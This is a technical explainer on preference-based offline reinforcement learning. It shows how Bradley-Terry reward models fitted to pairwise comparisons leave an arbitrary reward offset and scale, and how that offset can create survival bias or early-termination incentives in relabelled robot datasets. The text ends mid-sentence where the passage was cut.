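# The arbitrary offset and scale of Bradley-Terry rewards used to relabel offline datasets

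## How does a dataset without rewards get its rewards from human comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a controller, or policy, learns by trial and error. At each step, it receives the current state (for a simulated robot, its joint angles and velocities), chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of these rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions, with no new interaction. This suits robots and vehicles, where practice is expensive and a half-trained policy can do damage.

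Somebody has to supply the rewards, and writing them by hand is slow. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) repeatedly adjusted the reward for a simulated car and ended up with eight terms, including +20 for reaching the goal, −40 for a collision and −0.3 for every time step to make the car finish quickly. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people have the easier task of watching two short recordings of behaviour and picking the better one. Researchers then fit a model whose rewards would explain those choices.

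Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their agent kept practising while contractors judged its recent attempts. In the offline version, people judge old recordings instead. In *Beyond Reward* (2023), Kang, Shi and colleagues credit Shin and Brown with the first offline attempt in 2021, which combined the existing reward-learning step with an existing offline algorithm. The method has changed little since. Yang, Hsu and colleagues still describe it as the usual two-stage pipeline in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), where they propose a replacement.

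### From recordings to rewards

The dataset starts as a log with no rewards. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write each entry as a triple (s, a, s′) of the state, the action, and the state that followed. In benchmark experiments there is a true reward, but the researchers withhold it from training and use it afterwards for scoring. Benchmark files also mark where each episode (one continuous run from a start to a stop) ended, and those marks stay in the data when the rewards are removed.

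The researchers draw pairs of segments from this log. Segments are short runs of consecutive transitions, all of the same length. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drew theirs uniformly at random. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) describes one way to do this, which is to pick two recorded trajectories at random and then a random segment from each. The segments in these datasets are 100 steps long, and there are only 500 labelled pairs for some locomotion datasets and 100 for others. Yuan and colleagues used 2,000 pairs per task. Their locomotion and maze segments last 200 steps, or four seconds of video.

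The choice of annotators varies more than the rest of the procedure. Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 crowdworkers, none with a background in reinforcement learning or robotics. They gave each worker written rules and five worked examples, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of expert judgments. These measures brought agreement with the experts to 98% on a left-turn driving task. Kim and colleagues labelled their pairs themselves, reasoning that crowd labels for control tasks can be noisy, and later work such as *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reuses their labels.

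Much of the research replaces the human judge with a scripted teacher, which adds up the hidden true rewards in each of the two segments and picks the segment with the larger sum. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses scripted labels on every locomotion dataset but one, while *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced labels for locomotion and mazes. Kim and colleagues compared human and scripted labels and found high rates of disagreement on all their tasks. Good results with a scripted teacher are therefore only weak evidence of what human choices would have produced.

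The next step turns choices into numbers. Write r̂(s, a) for the reward that the model assigns to an action in a state, and R̂(σ) for the partial return of a segment σ, the plain sum of r̂ over its steps. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, assumes that the probability of preferring one segment is a logistic function of the difference in partial returns:

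P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R̂(σ¹) − R̂(σ⁰)] / τ))

Here σ¹ ≻ σ⁰ means that the rater prefers σ¹, and τ is the temperature, which sets how noisy the raters' choices are. Christiano and colleagues compare the idea to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. If the partial returns are 12 and 10, raters prefer the better segment 88% of the time at τ = 1 and 73% of the time at τ = 2, where their choices are noisier. As τ approaches zero, the choice becomes certain, as it is with the scripted teacher. Yang and colleagues include τ in their formula. Yuan and colleagues omit it, as do Kim and colleagues, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

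Fitting means adjusting r̂, usually a small neural network, until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [ y log P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) + (1 − y) log P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) ]

The label y is 1 if the rater chose σ¹, 0 if the rater chose σ⁰, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example with τ = 1, picking the segment with 12 adds 0.13 to the loss and picking the one with 10 adds 2.13, so a surprising choice changes the network much more than an expected one.

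People don't label individual steps, so the network has to learn the rewards of 400 steps from one choice among three options (left, right, equal). It can divide the credit among them only because similar states recur in many segments with different outcomes. Kim and colleagues doubted that people weigh every step equally, so they built a model in which some steps count for more and the reward can depend on earlier steps. An unweighted sum of step rewards remains the common baseline.

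After fitting the reward model, the researchers run it on every transition in the dataset, including the great majority that no rater saw, and fill the empty reward column with its outputs. Any standard offline algorithm can then train on the relabelled dataset. Yuan and colleagues consider it convenient to separate reward learning from policy learning, since each can use whatever method works best. The separation also means that the algorithm receives only the reward values, with no record of which of their properties the raters' choices supported.

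Christiano and colleagues had tested something close to this, with poor results. When they collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the task and the agent exploited the gaps. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced very long rallies. They concluded that people must give feedback throughout training. However, their agent could move away from the behaviour that people had judged. Offline algorithms restrict this, so the warning applies to them only partly.

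### Return, value and the end of an episode

What the algorithm does with the relabelled rewards depends on a few definitions. The return from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards from there on,

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead carries a weight of 0.37. (The partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula has no such discount. Christiano and colleagues point out that this treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within a segment.) The value function V(s) gives the expected return of a policy that starts in state s.

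Most offline algorithms do not add up long chains of rewards to estimate V. They use bootstrapping, which estimates the value of a state from the current estimate of the next state's value. For each recorded transition the algorithm computes a target,

r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

and nudges its estimate for s towards it. The termination flag d is 1 if the episode really ended at this transition and 0 otherwise. With d = 0 the target is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. With d = 1 the second term vanishes and only the reward remains.

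When a one-legged hopping robot falls over, the task terminates and no reward can follow. Textbooks often describe termination as a move into an absorbing state, an imagined state that the robot never leaves. The reward in that state is zero by convention, so its value is also zero. Setting d = 1 puts this zero value into the target.

If a running robot's recording stops at step 1,000 only because the simulator reached its limit, the ending is a time-out, and the correct flag is d = 0. If the robot would have kept receiving a reward of 0.5 per step indefinitely, its value at γ = 0.99 is 50, but setting d = 1 would make the target 0.5. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that, in a small grid of cells, an agent that treated time-outs as real endings failed to learn the policy that is best when there is no limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements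 from bootstrapping through time-outs, particularly on tasks where the robot often reaches the limit, and notes that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

Most offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions missing from the data. If the value estimate for such an action is too high, no new experience will correct it, and a policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate will favour overestimated actions. As Kang and colleagues summarise the field, these algorithms restrict the policy to actions like those in the data, or they build pessimism into the value estimates or into a learned model of the environment.

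### The benchmark tasks

Most of the evidence on relabelled rewards comes from four simulated tasks in D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Hopper is a one-legged robot that should jump forward as fast as it can, and walker2d is a two-legged robot that should walk fast and keep its balance. Episodes of both end when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. Halfcheetah is a running robot whose episodes don't end at a fall, so they all last 1,000 steps. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze to a goal, and the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

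The locomotion datasets differ in how well trained the recorded policies were. "Medium" contains recordings of a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" contains everything a policy did in training until it was half trained, and "medium-expert" mixes recordings of a half-trained policy and an expert policy in equal parts. Scores always use the true reward, scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

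Yuan and colleagues trained three offline algorithms on these datasets with their crowdsourced rewards. Averaged over the nine locomotion datasets, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) scored 73, against 82 with the true rewards, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) scored 50, against 78. On hopper medium-replay, IQL scored 87 with the learned rewards. CQL, given rewards from the same kind of model fitted to the same choices, scored 1.8, about as badly as random behaviour, although it reached 95 with the true rewards. When a transformer replaced the simple network as the reward model, IQL scored 23 and CQL 53 on that dataset. These figures are noisy, with three training runs per score, and the experiment did not vary the offset or scale of the rewards, so it cannot show whether either caused CQL's collapse. Still, the results make it unlikely that a reward model that predicts choices well will suit every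 algorithm equally.

### What the raters never judge

The instructions Yuan and colleagues gave their raters show the limits of the information in the comparisons. For hopper, if both robots jump steadily, the rater should prefer the one that travels further. If only one lands badly or is "about to fall", the rater should prefer the other. If both have these problems, the rater should prefer the one that kept jumping normally for longer or got further. The rules for walker2d are similar, and in AntMaze the rater looks at progress towards the target. Choices made under these rules will make the reward for stumbling lower than the reward for steady jumping, which is desirable.

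But the comparisons only place stumbling relative to jumping. When an episode ends in a fall, the bootstrapped target gives the absorbing state a value of zero, so the rewards for continuing are measured against zero. No rater compared a second of hopping with nothing at all, because the segments in each comparison had to be the same length. An episode that ends in a fall after 60 steps is too short to supply a 100-step segment. Since adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as Choi and colleagues note, the fitted rewards could be well above or well below zero.

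Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the endings. Stopping an episode when a simulated robot falls gives the agent information about the task that no human supplied, so they let the robots run on and replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn like everything else. That fix doesn't work for a fixed dataset, because the recordings already stop where the robot fell. The designers of the driving reward deliberately chose −0.3 per step to penalize longer drives. A fitted reward model also gives steps some average reward, but nobody chose it, and raters who compare only clips of live behaviour provide no information about what ending an episode is worth.

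## What do pairwise comparisons leave undetermined?

The missing zero follows from the Bradley-Terry formula in a few lines. Suppose that someone adds an offset c to the reward of every step. A segment with |σ| steps then has a partial return of R̂(σ) + c|σ|. The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two partial returns, which becomes

R̂(σ¹) − R̂(σ⁰) + c(|σ¹| − |σ⁰|)

If both segments have 100 steps, the last term is zero and the predicted probabilities don't change. The loss is then the same for c = 0.01 and c = 1,000, however many comparisons the researchers collect. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and conclude that the choice between such reward functions is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that their learning problem leaves the position of the rewards "underdetermined".

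Small changes to the model still leave the offset c undetermined. A temperature only divides the offset's contribution to the difference between segments, which is already zero. Discounting later steps by a factor γ makes the offset add c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to any segment of n steps, which cancels between two segments of the same length. The offset also cancels under any other weighting of the steps, as long as the weights in both segments add up to the same total.

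If one segment has 100 steps and the other has 60, adding an offset of 0.1 to the reward at each step would raise the difference in their total rewards by 4 and multiply the predicted odds of preferring the longer segment by about 55. Comparisons between segments of unequal length would therefore provide evidence about the offset c, but the standard procedure excludes them.

### What sets the offset during training

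A fitted network still outputs definite numbers, so something must set their average level. In most reward models the last layer is linear:

r̂(s, a) = w · h(s, a) + b

Here h(s, a) is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the state and action, w is a list of weights, and b is a single number called the output bias. Over a segment of n steps, b contributes nb to the partial return. Training changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. For b and one labelled pair, the gradient is

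∂loss/∂b = (P − y)(n − n)/τ = 0

with P short for P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰). The two segments contribute equal and opposite amounts whatever the rater chose, so the comparisons never move b from its starting value. PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, draws that value at random by default, from between −0.0625 and 0.0625 if the last layer has 256 inputs. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all parameters a little at each update, will gradually bring b towards zero. (The cancellation is exact only up to rounding error. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even rounding errors can make b drift.)

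The average reward can be nonzero even when the bias is zero. The average over the dataset is w · h̄ + b, where h̄ is the average of h(s, a). Training on the comparisons changes w and the earlier layers to fit differences between segments, and this shifts the average as a side effect. In a table with a separate reward for each state and action, each update raises some entries and lowers others by the same total, so the sum never leaves its initial value. In a network, many states share the same weights, so the increases and decreases no longer cancel, but the resulting drift carries no information about what people want. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can predict the raters' choices equally well and have average rewards of opposite sign.

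Some implementations pass the output through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The bias b then does receive a gradient. Tanh is steep near zero and flat near its limits, so a change in b moves a step's reward at the rate 1 − r̂², and the effects on the two segments no longer cancel exactly. However, this gradient does not determine the right offset. If the learned rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, adding any constant between −0.9 and 0.9 gives rewards that tanh can also produce and that predict the same choices. The range of possible offsets shrinks as the rewards spread out toward −1 and 1. Their midpoint then approaches zero because tanh's range is centered there, not because of the raters' choices.

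### Scale comes in units of rater noise

The comparisons determine only the ratio of reward to temperature, because multiplying every reward and the temperature τ by the same factor leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The usual choice of τ = 1 sets the scale so that raters pick the better of two segments 73% of the time when their partial returns differ by one unit. The size of the unit therefore depends on how noisy the raters are and has no fixed relation to distance travelled or falls avoided.

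Changing the raters therefore changes the rewards. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two segments 95% of the time and careless raters choose it 60% of the time. The careful raters' choices imply a difference in partial return of ln(95/5) = 2.94, and the careless raters' imply ln(60/40) = 0.41. If each group makes half the choices, 77.5% favour the better segment, which implies a difference of 1.24. Adding the careless raters cuts the fitted difference by more than half, although the task and recordings are the same.

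Mixing can also distort the proportions between rewards. If half the raters guess at random, agreement cannot exceed 75%, so no fitted difference on a directly compared pair should exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10, however obvious the better segment is. Large differences shrink by a larger factor than small ones, so no single scale factor can undo the distortion.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless choices by assuming a 10% chance that the rater responds at random. Under the plain formula, 90% agreement implies a reward difference of 2.20. With the 10% allowance, the non-random choices must agree more than 90% of the time to produce the same overall rate, so the implied difference rises to ln 17 = 2.83. For the same labels, the assumed error rate therefore makes the implied reward difference 29% larger.

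People's noise levels also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some subjects the partial returns of the segments, trained others to judge by a chosen rule, and reworded the question for others. The first two methods brought choices close to the intended rule, and rewording had weaker effects. They present this as a way to get better data, and it probably is. If the choices also become more consistent, the fitted rewards should become larger even though the subjects' goals have not changed.

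When the labels are perfectly consistent, no finite scale minimizes the loss. If a reward function ranks every labelled pair correctly, doubling all its rewards keeps every ranking correct and makes every prediction more confident, so the loss falls. For a pair whose partial returns differ by 2, the loss is 0.127 at the original scale, 0.018 at twice the scale and 0.00005 at five times the scale. It approaches zero as the scale goes to infinity. In practice, the gradients become tiny, and training ends after a number of updates that the researchers chose for other reasons.

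Scripted teachers always produce consistent labels, apart from ties, so label noise doesn't limit the scale of the reward on the training pairs. The same can happen with human labels, because a network with tens of thousands of weights may be able to fit all of a few hundred choices, including the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues limited overfitting by holding out about 37% of the labels and penalizing large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This procedure also helps to set the scale. A tanh output limits the scale more weakly, since the partial returns of two 100-step segments can still differ by almost 200.

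Temperature and scale are also no longer perfectly interchangeable when the loss penalizes large weights. Knox and colleagues point out that scaling the reward may affect other terms in the loss, while changing the temperature does not. At a higher temperature, the network needs larger rewards to make equally confident predictions, and the penalty discourages larger rewards.

### Why relabelled rewards can look flat

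Suppose that raters choose one 25-step segment over another 90% of the time. With τ = 1, the difference in partial return must be ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20. Spread over 25 steps, this is 0.088 per step. The raters are nearly unanimous, yet the average rewards of good and bad behaviour differ by less than a tenth of a unit. Longer segments make the difference smaller still:

| Share of raters who choose the better segment | Difference in partial return | Per step, 25 steps | Per step, 100 steps | Per step, 200 steps |
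|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.088 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.184 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

The offset has no such limit. A randomly initialized bias of 0.06 is almost three times the per-step reward difference that the raters' choices support at 90% agreement on 100-step segments.

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed this flatness in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained reward models on crowdsourced labels from Yuan and colleagues, which compare 200-step segments in the locomotion tasks. They plotted the true and learned rewards for the first 100 steps of the worst halfcheetah trajectory in the medium-expert data. The true reward varied clearly from state to state, but the raw learned reward hardly varied. They think such indistinct rewards make it harder to learn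 a policy.

The arithmetic is a simple explanation, but their plot does not prove it. The figures in the table are averages over whole segments. If a robot stumbles for only 10 of 200 steps, a difference of 2.20 could appear as 0.22 on each of those steps and zero on the other 190. A network that gives similar rewards to similar states will tend to spread the difference more evenly, and too little training would also flatten the rewards.

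### More than one free constant

Pairwise comparisons leave more than a constant undetermined. If a function f(s, a) has the same sum over both segments in every compared pair, adding it to the learned reward doesn't change the predicted preference for any of those pairs. A constant satisfies this condition when the segments are equally long, and so do many functions that vary from step to step.

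For example, suppose each hop of a robot takes exactly 20 timesteps, so every 100-step segment contains five complete hops. Adding 1 to the reward at each take-off and subtracting 1 at each landing leaves every segment's total unchanged, so comparisons among these segments cannot show whether the reward belongs to the take-off or the landing. Segments where the rhythm changes would help to separate the two.

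Each labelled pair imposes one equation on f. Five hundred pairs of 100-step segments therefore give 500 equations for up to 100,000 unknown rewards, one for each different step. The labels do not constrain the rewards of steps outside these segments, including those in episodes too short to supply a segment. The network fills these gaps by giving similar rewards to similar states. This usually works well enough to be useful, but it relies on the network's design, and the raters have not confirmed the result.

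The freedom matters most when the labelled pairs fall into separate groups. Suppose a maze has two corridors, and raters only compare clips from the same corridor. Adding 5 to every reward in the left corridor and subtracting 5 from every reward in the right leaves the predictions for these comparisons unchanged, because raters never judged one corridor against the other. Unlike a constant added to all rewards, this error gives the robot a reason to prefer one corridor.

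Drawing both segments at random from the whole dataset, as Kim and colleagues did, usually creates comparisons between groups. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead assume that both segments in a pair start from the same state. Under that design, if segments from two starting states never pass through any of the same states, their rewards can have separate offsets. A few comparisons across groups link these offsets, but only imprecisely. If raters see 20 similar cross-group pairs and choose the same group 15 times, the estimated difference in partial return is 1.10 with a standard error of about 0.5.

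Changing the reward model halfway through relabelling would have a similar effect, because the old and new models have different offsets. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained an agent while people judged its behaviour. They relabelled all its stored experience each time they updated the reward model, so that the agent could reuse old experience despite the changing reward. Relabelling everything also ensures that all the stored rewards share the same offset.

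Many researchers train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons and average their outputs. Each model has its own offset and scale. The offsets average into another arbitrary constant, but models with larger scales count for more in the average. If one model scores an action 0.05 above an alternative and another scores it 0.20 below, the average puts it 0.075 below, even if the second model's larger numbers come only from longer training. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues, and later Tu and colleagues, normalised each model's outputs before averaging.

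Members of an ensemble can output very different rewards for a state merely because their offsets differ. This can mislead researchers, who often treat such disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues selected new pairs for labelling by how much the members' predicted choices varied. Offsets cannot affect this measure because they cancel within each member's prediction, but differences in scale still can.

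### What unlimited data would settle

Knox and colleagues examine mathematically whether more labels would close these gaps. They imagine a dataset that compares every possible pair of segments of some length infinitely often. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that best fits these comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true reward function. This is a modest requirement, since the reward values can be wrong as long as they lead to the same optimal behaviour.

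Under the partial-return model, two reward functions that differ by a constant produce identical choices, yet they can have different optimal policies in tasks where episodes can end after different numbers of steps. Knox and colleagues also show that comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, with no free constant or scale. This is compatible with the cancellation proof because the two results rest on different assumptions. Skalse and colleagues take the temperature as known, which fixes the scale. They also allow comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length, including a single step and an empty piece with no steps.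 An empty piece has a return of zero, so the odds that a rater prefers a single step to an empty piece determine that step's reward. Requiring segments of equal length rules out this comparison. Skalse and colleagues mention restrictions on length as a question for future work, and the cancellation proof answers part of it.

Both works find that noise in the choices is useful, because how often a rater errs shows how much better one segment is than the other. The choices of a perfectly consistent rater show only which one is better. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a prize and a loss of 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A consistent rater who compares single outcomes ranks the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the labels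 cannot show which action is better.

With noisy choices at τ = 1, the rater would mistakenly choose safety over the prize about 12 times in 100,000 if the prize were 9, and about twice in 100,000 if it were 11. Unlimited data would reveal this difference, but a few hundred labels will not. Skalse and colleagues show that when labels are consistent, how much they leave undetermined depends on the task. A ranking of all pieces of behaviour fixes the rewards up to a scale factor in some tasks, but in others it reveals only the order of the rewards and whether each is positive, negative or zero.

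Comparisons of single steps can fail to determine which behavior is best, even when noise in the rater's choices reveals the size of the reward differences. Suppose an agent can either fail at once, for a reward of −10, or finish in two ordinary steps with equal rewards. If each ordinary step has a reward of −4, finishing totals −8 and is better than failing. If each has a reward of −6, finishing totals −12 and is worse. A rater who compares single steps without noise prefers the ordinary step in both cases, and Knox and colleagues use a task of this form to show that such comparisons are not enough. Noisy choices would distinguish these two cases, because the gap between the steps is 6 in the first and 4 in the second. But they would not distinguish rewards of −4 and −10 from rewards of −14 and −20, which have the same gap but make failing at once better.

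Knox and colleagues propose that people judge segments by regret rather than partial return. Regret measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones. They prove that this model is identifiable. Adding a constant to the reward can change which decisions are best, which changes the regret and therefore the predicted choices. However, fitting the model requires working out the best possible behaviour for each candidate reward function, which is much harder than adding up rewards.

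If raters judge segments by regret but researchers fit a model that assumes they judge by summed reward, the constant is again undetermined. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that the fitted function then approximates the optimal advantage, the amount by which an action falls short of the best action in the same state. The best action has an advantage of exactly zero, which would fix the constant, but the usual loss does not enforce this because a constant added to every advantage cancels between equal-length segments.

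Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of whole episodes leave only two things undetermined, the rewards of unreachable transitions and any added term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), known as potential shaping. Φ assigns a number to each state and must be the same in every starting state and zero in every terminal state. If the task never terminates, setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere adds c to every step's reward, so the comparisons don't determine the offset. If episodes from the same starting state can terminate after different numbers of steps, no permitted Φ adds the same non-zero constant to every step before termination, so the comparisons do determine the offset.

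## When does an added constant change which behaviour is best?

Adding a constant to every reward changes a policy's return by an amount that depends only on how long its episodes last. Let J be the policy's expected discounted return under the rewards r, and let T be the number of steps in an episode, which is infinite if the episode never terminates. If every reward r becomes kr + c, with a positive scale k and an offset c, the return becomes

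E[Σ γᵗ(k r_t + c)] = kJ + cL

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0 to T − 1. L is the discounted length, the expected sum of the discount weights over the steps of an episode:

L = E[1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)] = (1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the discounted length is 45 for an episode that ends after 60 steps, 87 for one that ends after 200, and 100 for one that never ends.

If all policies have the same L, the offset adds the same amount to every return and doesn't change the ranking. This holds for tasks that never end and for tasks whose episodes all have the same number of steps, such as halfcheetah. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) remark in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that a reward of kr + b leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies every value by k and adds b/(1 − γ). But 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted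 length of an endless episode, so their derivation covers only tasks in which no action can end the episode.

When discounted lengths differ, the ranking can change. Policies 1 and 2 tie when kJ₁ + cL₁ = kJ₂ + cL₂, so they swap rank at

c/k = (J₁ − J₂) / (L₂ − L₁)

Only the ratio of the offset c to the scale k matters here. Multiplying all the relabelled rewards by ten multiplies both c and k by ten, so the best policy stays the same. Noisier labels shrink k but don't change a randomly initialized offset. In the earlier example, adding careless raters cut a fitted difference from 2.94 to 1.24, so the same offset has 2.4 times as much influence on which policy is best.

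Each policy's return is a straight line in c with slope L, and the best policy at any offset is the one with the highest line. As c rises, steeper lines overtake flatter ones, so a higher offset can only move the optimum towards longer episodes. If the offset is positive and large enough, the best policy makes the episode last as long as possible, while a large enough negative offset makes it best to end the episode as soon as possible. The policy that is best under the true reward stays best over some interval between these extremes, and the width of that interval depends on the task.

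### Two small tasks

Suppose that γ = 0.9, so that an endless episode has a discounted length of 10. In a goal task, the agent can finish at once, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or wander forever and earn 0. In a balance task, the agent can stay up and earn 1 per step forever, or fall, which earns 0 on one step and ends the episode. With k = 1, the returns are:

| Policy | J | L | Return with offset c |
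|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal task: finish at once | 1 | 1 | 1 + c |
| Goal task: wander forever | 0 | 10 | 10c |
| Balance task: stay up | 10 | 10 | 10 + 10c |
| Balance task: fall at once | 0 | 1 | c |

Wandering beats finishing once c exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11. At c = 0.2, finishing earns 1.2 and wandering earns 2. Falling beats staying up once c is below −10/9, or about −1.11. At c = −1.2, falling earns −1.2 and staying up earns −2. At c = −1, staying up is still better, because it earns 0 while falling takes one step and so earns −1.

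The limit in the goal task is the same however far away the goal is. If the agent needs n steps to reach it, the return from finishing and the extra discounted length of wandering both shrink by the factor γ^(n−1), so their ratio remains (1 − γ)/γ. This ratio depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it is 1/99, or about 0.01. An example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows why the limit is so low. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains little by arriving sooner. The two extra steps have a combined discount weight of about 1.7, so an offset above about 0.01 makes the slower route better.

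The limit for the balance task is much lower, −1.01 at γ = 0.99, because the task gives a reward of 1 on every step. Rewards fitted to preferences can have much smaller differences per step. Suppose the reward for steady hopping is 0.022 per step higher than for stumbling, the difference implied when raters prefer hopping in 90% of comparisons between 100-step segments, and that stumbling has a reward of zero before the offset. One robot hops steadily forever, and another stumbles for 60 steps and falls. At γ = 0.99, the steady robot has J = 2.2 and L = 100, and the stumbling robot has J = 0 and L = 45. The stumbling robot has the higher return when the offset is below −0.04. A random output bias of up to 0.0625 in either direction can be enough to put the offset below this value.

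In some tasks, an offset c can change the best policy by being either too low or too high. If the goal is three steps away and there is a pit one step away, walking to the goal gives J = 0.81 and L = 2.71 at γ = 0.9, while stepping into the pit gives J = 0 and L = 1. Walking to the goal is the best policy only when c is between −0.47 and 0.11. Stepping into the pit is better below that range, and wandering is better above it.

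### The value of having ended

The offset has this effect because it changes the reward of live steps but leaves the absorbing state at zero. In the goal task at c = 0.2, we can subtract 0.2 from the reward of every step, including the imagined steps after the end. Every policy now has infinitely many steps, so the subtraction lowers every policy's return by 2 and cannot change their ranking. Live steps regain their original rewards, but the absorbing state now has a reward of −0.2 per step. Finishing has a return of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 and wandering has a return of 0, the same gap of 0.8 as before.

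Adding c to the reward at every step before the episode ends is therefore equivalent to leaving those rewards unchanged and subtracting c at every step after it ends. The offset therefore affects how good ending the episode is compared with continuing. If the available steps have positive rewards, ending the episode means missing further reward, which creates survival bias, an incentive to prolong the episode. If they have negative rewards, ending the episode avoids further negative reward, so the agent has an incentive to end it quickly by any means it can find.

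*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) makes the same point about the usual convention of setting the value after termination to zero. Zero is too low when all the rewards are positive and too high when they are all negative. The paper instead sets this value low on purpose, whatever the rewards are. This makes sense for a robot that might fall, but in a task that ends in success, a low enough value would make wandering the best policy.

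Potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state gives the same result. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that when an episode of n steps ends in a state with non-zero potential, its return keeps an extra term γⁿΦ(s_n). Here that term is −cγⁿ/(1 − γ), the part of cL that depends on the episode's length.

The best behaviour depends on how much reward the agent can collect by carrying on, not on the sign of a single reward. Knox and colleagues give a rule for tasks with predictable transitions and no discounting, based on loops, or stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. The best policy never terminates if any loop has a positive total reward, because the agent can repeat that loop without limit, and it must terminate if every loop has a negative total. The rule predicted performance well in their gridworld experiments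 with learned rewards. It also fits the limit of (1 − γ)/γ in the goal task, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

Survival bias comes from the rewards, whereas the survival instinct described in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes from pessimistic algorithms that stay close to their data whatever the rewards are.

### The same bias in imitation learning

Researchers had already met this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert and receives no reward from the task. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from the expert. Two common formulas for the agent's reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both give more reward for actions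 that resemble the expert's, but the choice between them can change which behaviour is best.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an agent can earn more by delaying the goal than by copying the expert. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead step back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A well-trained discriminator gives the backward step almost no reward, because the expert never takes it, but the agent then collects the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 a second time. At γ = 0.99, the detour earns more than the expert's route if the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 is at least 2% of the reward for the final move. With the paper's discriminator values, it is about 63%.

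Their hopper experiment is more striking. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so every step had the same positive reward and the agent learned nothing from the expert. Maximizing the return then means maximizing the discounted episode length. The agent still reached a true return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on hopper is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward contains much information about hopping.

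Their correction is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too. They append an absorbing state to each recording that ended in termination, both the expert's and the agent's, and mark it with an extra input so that the discriminator can recognize it. The return from the last live step is then

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a) / (1 − γ)

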